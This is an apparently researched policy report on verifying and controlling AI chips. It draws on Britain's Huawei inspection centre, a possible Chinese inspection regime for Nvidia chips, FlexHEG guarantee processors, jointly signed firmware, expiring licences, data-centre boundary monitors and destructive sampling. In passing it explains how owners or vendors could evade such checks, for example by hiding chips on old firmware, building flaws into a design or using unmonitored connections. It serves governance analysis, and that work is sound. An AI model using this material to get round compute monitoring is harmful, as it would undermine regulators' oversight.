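Replacing Huawei's equipment has been expensive. City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* also quotes a Vodafone executive who said the company had scaled back 5G because of the work. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports an analyst's view that the replacement work has also held back 5G performance in London. A buyer who relies on inspection and later decides to remove the equipment may therefore have to pay for both the original and its replacement.

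The inspections have become less visible. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says the board's 2021 report was the last to appear for at least two years. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since closed the board and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Ministers may still receive good information, but a foreign company or a smaller operator can no longer learn much from Britain's inspections.

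### What inspection could settle

The centre gave Britain detailed knowledge of particular versions of particular products. Operators learned which flaws to fix and which equipment to keep off the public internet. The NCSC said it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. For about ten years, this was enough for British operators to keep buying from a supplier their government distrusted, although many already had Huawei equipment when the centre opened and would have found it expensive to replace.

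Inspectors' findings go out of date when the vendor changes the software, and Huawei often issued patches that altered much of a product. In 2019 it fixed a group of serious flaws in broadband equipment but added a command that could turn off some of the product's other protections. Inspectors found the problem, but they had to examine the fix as well as the original code. Operators have to choose between leaving known flaws open until each update is inspected and running code that no independent inspector has read.

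Hardware presents a similar difficulty. Inspectors can take apart one unit, but they have to assume the others match it. If the vendor chooses which unit to send, it could send a clean one. Taking units at random from operators' warehouses would make this cheating harder, though a chip's circuits are much more difficult to examine than its software.

Inspectors cannot find out what a government will order a company to do in the future. Britain could have required the centre to approve each update before operators installed it, so that a malicious update would have had to get past the inspectors. This would have reduced the risk from legal pressure on the vendor, but it would not have helped if the vendor's government had ordered the vendor to stop supplying updates.

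The British arrangement finally failed because a third country, the United States, restricted the supply of chips that Huawei needed. Washington could do this without a kill switch or access to Huawei's equipment, and British operators then had to plan for a future without reliable upgrades. China is more exposed to this risk with Nvidia, because the government that controls the supply is also the one China suspects of wanting a backdoor.

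### A similar centre for Nvidia chips in China

A Chinese centre could give the CAC much better evidence than Nvidia's public denial did. To match what Huawei provided in Britain, Nvidia would have to disclose:

- the complete source code of its firmware and drivers, with the tools needed to build them
- a full description of the chip's control registers, most of which it has never explained
- the design of the circuits that start the chip, check signatures and manage power, where Yuyuan Tantian suggested a shutdown function could be
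- its procedures for protecting the signing key, including who can authorise a new firmware file

Inspectors need to know how Nvidia uses its firmware-signing key, but the company would not have to hand over the key itself. A copy would let Chinese officials sign their own firmware for Nvidia chips around the world.

The task should be easier in one respect than it was with Huawei. If the centre could build exactly the same firmware files that Nvidia ships from the source code, a data centre could use its chips' attestation reports to confirm that the chips were running inspected firmware. Chinese buyers could also agree to install only approved updates. But the inspectors would first have to establish that the chips' circuits produced accurate reports.

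Nvidia would have strong reasons to refuse. Its chip designs and software are among its most valuable secrets, and Chinese competitors would benefit from even a small leak. The centre would also give a Chinese security agency an early view of flaws in products used by American companies and governments. Britain has sometimes withheld the details of a serious flaw from Huawei, and Nvidia would find that practice much more threatening if Beijing adopted it.

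Washington might not allow the disclosure either. Its sanctions interrupted the transfer of Huawei's designs to a centre in Britain, a close ally, and it would probably be more reluctant to let Nvidia share advanced chip designs with Chinese state inspectors. If Washington refused, Nvidia could not provide the proof that Beijing demanded, whether or not the H20 had a backdoor.

Even if both governments agreed, a good result might not restore Nvidia's sales. Any thorough inspection would find ordinary flaws, and the CAC could call them security risks without publishing the details, as it did with Micron. If Beijing restricted the H20 mainly to help Chinese chipmakers, proof that the chip was safe would not change its policy. A centre would be most useful to a government that wanted to keep buying and needed a way to manage the risk, as Britain did in 2010.

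## Chip designs that both the buyer and the regulator could check

Britain's inspectors had to examine products that Huawei had designed without them. Some researchers would prefer a controlling device that the buyer, the seller and the regulator all check before anyone installs it, and that none of them can change alone afterwards. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. James Petrie, who had previously designed a renewable licence for AI chips, set it out in 2025 with Onni Aarne and two other colleagues. Their three-part study was for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

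### The parts of a FlexHEG device

FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an ordinary AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small separate computer that data and instructions pass through on their way to and from the AI chip. The secure enclosure is a sealed case that holds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the AI chip's memory.

The guarantee processor's basic job is to sign statements about what the AI chip has done. Suppose an agreement caps the computation used to train any one model, and three chips train a model together. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and passes the count on with the results. The regulator receives one signed statement that the total was below the cap, and learns nothing else about the model or its data. In principle, software alone can prove such claims, but the Institute for Progress (IFP) calls the available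 methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

With different firmware, the guarantee processor could also enforce the cap by refusing to let the chip continue.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which is enough if the chips only report. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a chip that enforces rules needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. A buyer could reasonably see that as a self-destruct mechanism. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of the study, tries to limit the danger by keeping the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A false alarm during maintenance could still destroy an expensive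 chip.

The guarantee processor can be simple enough for outsiders to audit, and its design can be public without exposing Nvidia's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne point out that controls built deep into the AI chip, like the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, are harder for the owner to remove but harder for outsiders to audit.

FlexHEG would do little to address one of China's main worries about the H20, because the AI chip inside the enclosure would still be Nvidia's secret design. A timer hidden in the chip would stop it whatever the guarantee processor did. But FlexHEG might make it harder to send a command to a hidden switch, since outside messages would have to pass through a processor that the buyer had helped to check.

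### One rule change, step by step

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how several governments could share control of the rules. Suppose the United States, China and a group of smaller states have agreed that nobody may link more than 10,000 of these chips together. Each of the three is an approver with its own private signing key, and the factory has put the matching public keys into every guarantee processor. Washington now wants to lower the limit to 5,000. The change would go roughly as follows:

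1. American engineers write new firmware for the guarantee processor and send the source code to the other two approvers.
2. Each approver examines the code. If it agrees to the change, it signs the hash of the firmware file.
3. A data centre in Shanghai receives the file and the signatures. They can arrive on a disk, so the chips need no internet connection.
4. The guarantee processor calculates the file's hash and checks each signature against its stored keys. It ignores unknown signers and counts each approver only once. If all three have signed, it installs the file.
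5. The new limit takes effect. The firmware has a fixed life, such as three months, which the processor measures with its own clock.
6. Before the three months are over, the approvers sign either new firmware or an extension of the current version. If they do neither, the chip locks.

China can block the change at the second step by refusing to sign, which keeps the limit at 10,000. Washington can block a Chinese proposal in the same way. This is much better for China than the present arrangement, in which Nvidia alone signs the firmware.

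The expiry date creates a second power, however, because approvers who cannot change the rules might still stop the chips by refusing to extend them. If an extension needs *k* signatures from *n* approvers, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Who can keep the current rules in force |
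|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one approver |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one approver | All three together |

Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a majority, which here means two signatures. The United States alone could not then shut down China's chips, but it could if the smaller states joined it. China would be safest if one signature were enough, since it could always extend its own chips' firmware. But a one-signature rule would also let China agree to the lower limit and then secretly keep some of its chips on the old firmware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which version they are running, though a chip that had supposedly gone missing could not be checked. They also propose using signing devices that would not approve two conflicting versions, but leave the details to future research.

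A rule of this kind would apply to every owner, so Washington could not use it to single out ByteDance. A carefully worded rule might still mainly affect one country, for example by slowing a type of model that only its companies use, but China could veto such a rule. ByteDance would have no veto and would depend on Beijing to act on its behalf. A Malaysian company would depend on whatever its government could negotiate within the group of smaller states.

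The larger problem is that this system suits an agreement in which both governments accept the same limit. Export controls are one-sided, and the United States has little reason to give China a veto over a rule meant to restrain it. Aarne and Petrie say that hardware for enforcing such controls would not need international trust, although openness about what it does would still be valuable. FlexHEG is therefore better suited to a future arms-control agreement than to the H20 dispute.

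### Reports without an off switch

The original plan in the study was for chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own, without having to report to anyone. The study now describes this as probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot observe whether its user has malicious intent, and early versions would need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns the chips and where they are. States might also see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

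*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats a report-only design as a serious alternative. The guarantee processor would sign statements but could not stop the chip, and nobody could force an update on it. The owner would know what each statement contained and could refuse to send it. The paper argues that this design would give governments no new coercive power.

This removes a buyer's fears that the guarantee processor could become a kill switch and that a compulsory update could impose new rules. It can also limit what the regulator learns. In a timed location check, for example, the chip could delay its reply so that the measurement showed only that it was in a permitted region.

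The buyer would still have reason to fear refusing, because a government could treat silence as evidence of smuggling and block the next shipment, much as Nvidia can now press neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence. Chips the buyer already owned would keep working, so it would lose less, and more slowly, than it would in a shutdown. The regulator would have to accept that it could detect a violation but not prevent one.

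### Licences that last for years

A regulator that wants some power to stop a chip could use a long-lasting offline licence. Petrie's sample licence allowed about eight days of continuous use. A licence that lasted a year would remove the fear of a sudden shutdown, because if a government stopped issuing licences during a crisis, chips would keep running until their existing ones ran out.

When licences expire matters as much as how long they last. If a country's licences all expired on 31 December, a refusal to renew them in early December could stop every chip within weeks. If the expiry dates were spread evenly over the year, about a twelfth of the chips would stop each month, and their owners would have time to move important work to the rest. Staggered licences would therefore address the danger of losing all the chips at once, which is what most distinguishes a state's position from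 a company's.

The buyer would still depend on a foreign office in the long run, although this may not matter much for an older chip. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI between 2.7 and 3.9 years after its successor's launch. The H20 and H200 already have successors, so a three-year licence might cover most of the time they remain useful for such work.

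Longer licences give honest buyers more notice, but they also let smuggled chips run for longer. They delay firmware fixes too, if the regulator relies on renewal to make owners install them. A compromise would be to let a chip with an expired licence continue in a restricted mode, perhaps only in small clusters or for approved models. The paper calls this a baseline ruleset. It would let a hospital keep using an AI model after its chips' licences lapsed, but the paper describes it as very hard to build, because nobody could reliably force owners to fix a mistake in the ruleset later.

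### Approval from several governments

Another way to reassure buyers is to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that multiple parties approve any enforcement action, though this requirement is easy to apply backwards.

An owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block a command to stop, so the only reliable off switch is a licence that expires unless governments renew it. Petrie's two-thirds rule for signing licences protects against forgery but makes a shutdown easier. With six regulators, a licence would need four signatures, so any three could stop the chip by withholding theirs. If one signature were enough, all six would have to refuse to sign.

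A buyer's protection therefore depends on how many governments must refuse to renew a licence, and which ones. If the six were the United States and five close allies, requiring all six to refuse would give a Chinese company little protection. The Clipper chip had a similar weakness, since the two agencies that held its keys belonged to the same government. If China were one of the six and could renew a licence alone, Chinese buyers would have no reason to fear an American shutdown through the licence. But Washington would then lose the main thing it wants from such a control, the ability to stop a chip smuggled to a Chinese military laboratory.

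### Monitors that each side builds for itself

The buyer and the regulator may find it easier to agree on a device outside the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed recording the data that crosses a data centre's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) later presented a design for a monitor at that boundary that doesn't require either side to trust a processor made by the other.

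The monitor sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It calculates a hash of each batch of data that passes and sends only the hashes to the regulator, while the data centre keeps the data. Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random and asks for the data they were calculated from. The data centre sends that data to a protected facility, which checks it without showing it to the regulator. If the data centre has altered its records, their hashes will not match the ones the regulator received.

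The two sides check each other with optical splitters, passive components that send part of the light in a fibre down a second path. The data centre uses one to confirm that the regulator receives only hashes and that the hashes are correct. The regulator uses others to check components that the data centre controls. The monitor must also fill some technical fields in the traffic with random numbers, and neither side would trust numbers the other had chosen. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the monitor then combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

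A buyer would no longer have to fear that the monitor was secretly copying its data to a foreign government. The monitor works with chips already in use and cannot change their firmware. But it would not protect the buyer against a hidden switch inside an Nvidia chip. The buyer would also have to accept physical surveillance of the building, because the method fails if the data centre has another connection to the outside world. All traffic passes through the monitor, so a fault in it could interrupt the service, and the buyer would want the right to repair it.

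Regulators have a different problem. An AI model does not always give exactly the same answer when rerun on the same input, and these small differences make it harder to tell an honest record from an altered one. Cankaya and colleagues think software that makes results exactly repeatable could solve this.

### Designers and factories that one side distrusts

Every design that puts a control in or beside the chip depends on who designs and makes the parts. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems facing controls built into AI chips. Publishing the design would not remove suspicion, because it could contain a weakness that looks like an innocent choice. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

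One proposal is to design the most sensitive parts from scratch, with engineers from each side justifying every choice to the others. An engineer who wanted to include a weakness would then have to defend it to people looking for one. This is slow, but it addresses suspicion during design, when a hidden function would be added.

If the two sides could not work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device, and the AI chip would run only while the two processors' outputs matched. China would not have to trust the American processor, because the Chinese one would expose any cheating. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative case in which this raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. For a $27,000 H200, the cost would rise from $1,350 to $2,700.

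If a device locks when its two processors disagree, either one can disable it. To protect itself against a dishonest American monitor, China would be accepting an American processor that could disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne note this risk of sabotage and also suggest using three processors and following the majority. That would help only if the third came from a supplier that both sides trusted more than they trusted each other.

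The United States and China could each make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the other's chips held in a strong case. Aarne and Petrie do not think this would work for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licence system might let one side restrict the other's chips.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to confirm that a factory has made a chip as designed. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks. Aarne and Petrie's version would put cameras and representatives from each bloc in the factory, have separate organisations make and test the processors, and allocate processors to test sites at random. That would require TSMC to let Chinese officials watch part of its production in Taiwan, which is hard to imagine at present.

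### Destroying some chips to check the rest

After the chips leave the factory, inspectors can take a random sample and test how each chip behaves. They would then take the sampled chips apart, make detailed images of their circuits and compare the images with the agreed design. This ruins the sampled chips, but inspectors can use the results to learn about the rest.

Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 chips and someone has altered 1% of them. If the buyer inspects 300 chosen at random, the chance that all of them are clean is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the buyer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The size of the order hardly affects this result, so inspection costs large buyers a smaller share of what they spend. The inspection destroys the chips, and at $27,000 each, 300 would cost $8.1 million, which is 3% of an order for 10,000 chips but only 0.3% of an order for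 100,000.

The method is much less likely to detect rare alterations. If someone had altered only one chip in 1,000, the same 300 inspections would have a 26% chance of finding one, and the buyer would need to inspect about 3,000 chips to restore the 95% chance. These figures also depend on inspectors always recognising an altered chip. If they missed half of them, the original 95% chance would fall to 78%.

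Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000, which would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. They would also distribute devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct the altered ones to a particular buyer. Random distribution would not have helped with the H20, because nearly all its buyers were in China.

Sampling fails if every chip has the same hidden flaw and the inspectors do not recognise it. The 300 chips would all match one another, and they would also match the design if the flaw was in the design. Inspecting 3,000 would not help, because the inspectors would still need to recognise the flaw, and if they could do that, one chip would be enough.

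That is close to the situation China fears. A government that wanted to disable a rival's computing power would want a kill switch in every chip, and the easiest way to do that would be to build it into the design. Sampling is more useful to a regulator who suspects that an owner has tampered with some of its chips, since those would differ from the rest.

To find a flaw that all the chips share, inspectors would have to work out what the circuits do. A Hopper chip has about 80 billion transistors, and Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches its design code as an unsolved research problem. The best argument for a small guarantee processor is that inspectors might be able to understand it in full, even though the AI chip beside it would remain too complex.

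### How long it would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, no complete system appears to exist. Their estimate could still be right, because it assumed a serious effort and nobody seems to have made one on that scale.

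Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that deployment could take two to four years if the new parts were easy to add to existing servers. If the system had to be built into new chips, they expected it to take 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced older ones in advanced AI work. They favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of a cluster, because companies other than Nvidia can make the card.

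They estimate that a major research effort would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Even the higher figure is less than two hours of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, so money is not the main obstacle. An outside team would need help from chipmakers and data centres, and neither has much reason to provide it unless governments or customers demand it.

### Prototypes and Chinese views

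The working prototypes address only parts of the problem. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which could help show what kind of work the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* cites another prototype that lets an evaluator test an AI model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the test. This second prototype relies on the security features of existing chips, so a buyer who distrusted the chipmaker would have little reason to trust the result.

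Wang et al. (2025) built a prototype, ccAI, that processes the data travelling between a computer and an attached AI chip to keep it confidential. It is designed to protect the user, not to inform a regulator, but a guarantee processor would need to handle the same kind of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have tested their monitor only in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that rewrites network traffic at that speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team.

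In a job notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h described a company called TamperSec that was hiring engineers to develop enclosures for AI hardware. Oxford University has set up a research group on these designs. The group expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page.

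According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a large AI model's calculations exactly repeatable with apparently little loss of speed. This is useful for verification because an inspector who reran a declared job could expect an identical result.

Chinese officials do not appear to have taken a public position on FlexHEG or any other jointly checked chip. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 called for Cold War-style international coordination on AI, but the passage Petrie and colleagues quote does not mention hardware. When People's Daily demanded security proofs from Nvidia in 2025, it did not say what would count as proof. A guarantee processor that Chinese engineers helped design would be better evidence than a blog post, though it would prove nothing about the chip next to it.

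Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely mainly on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include offline licences. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not objections based on sovereignty, which a buyer in China would raise first. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately and could often replace technology that does not exist yet. These inspections would require American or international inspectors to enter Chinese data centres, and Chinese inspectors to enter American ones if the agreement bound both sides.
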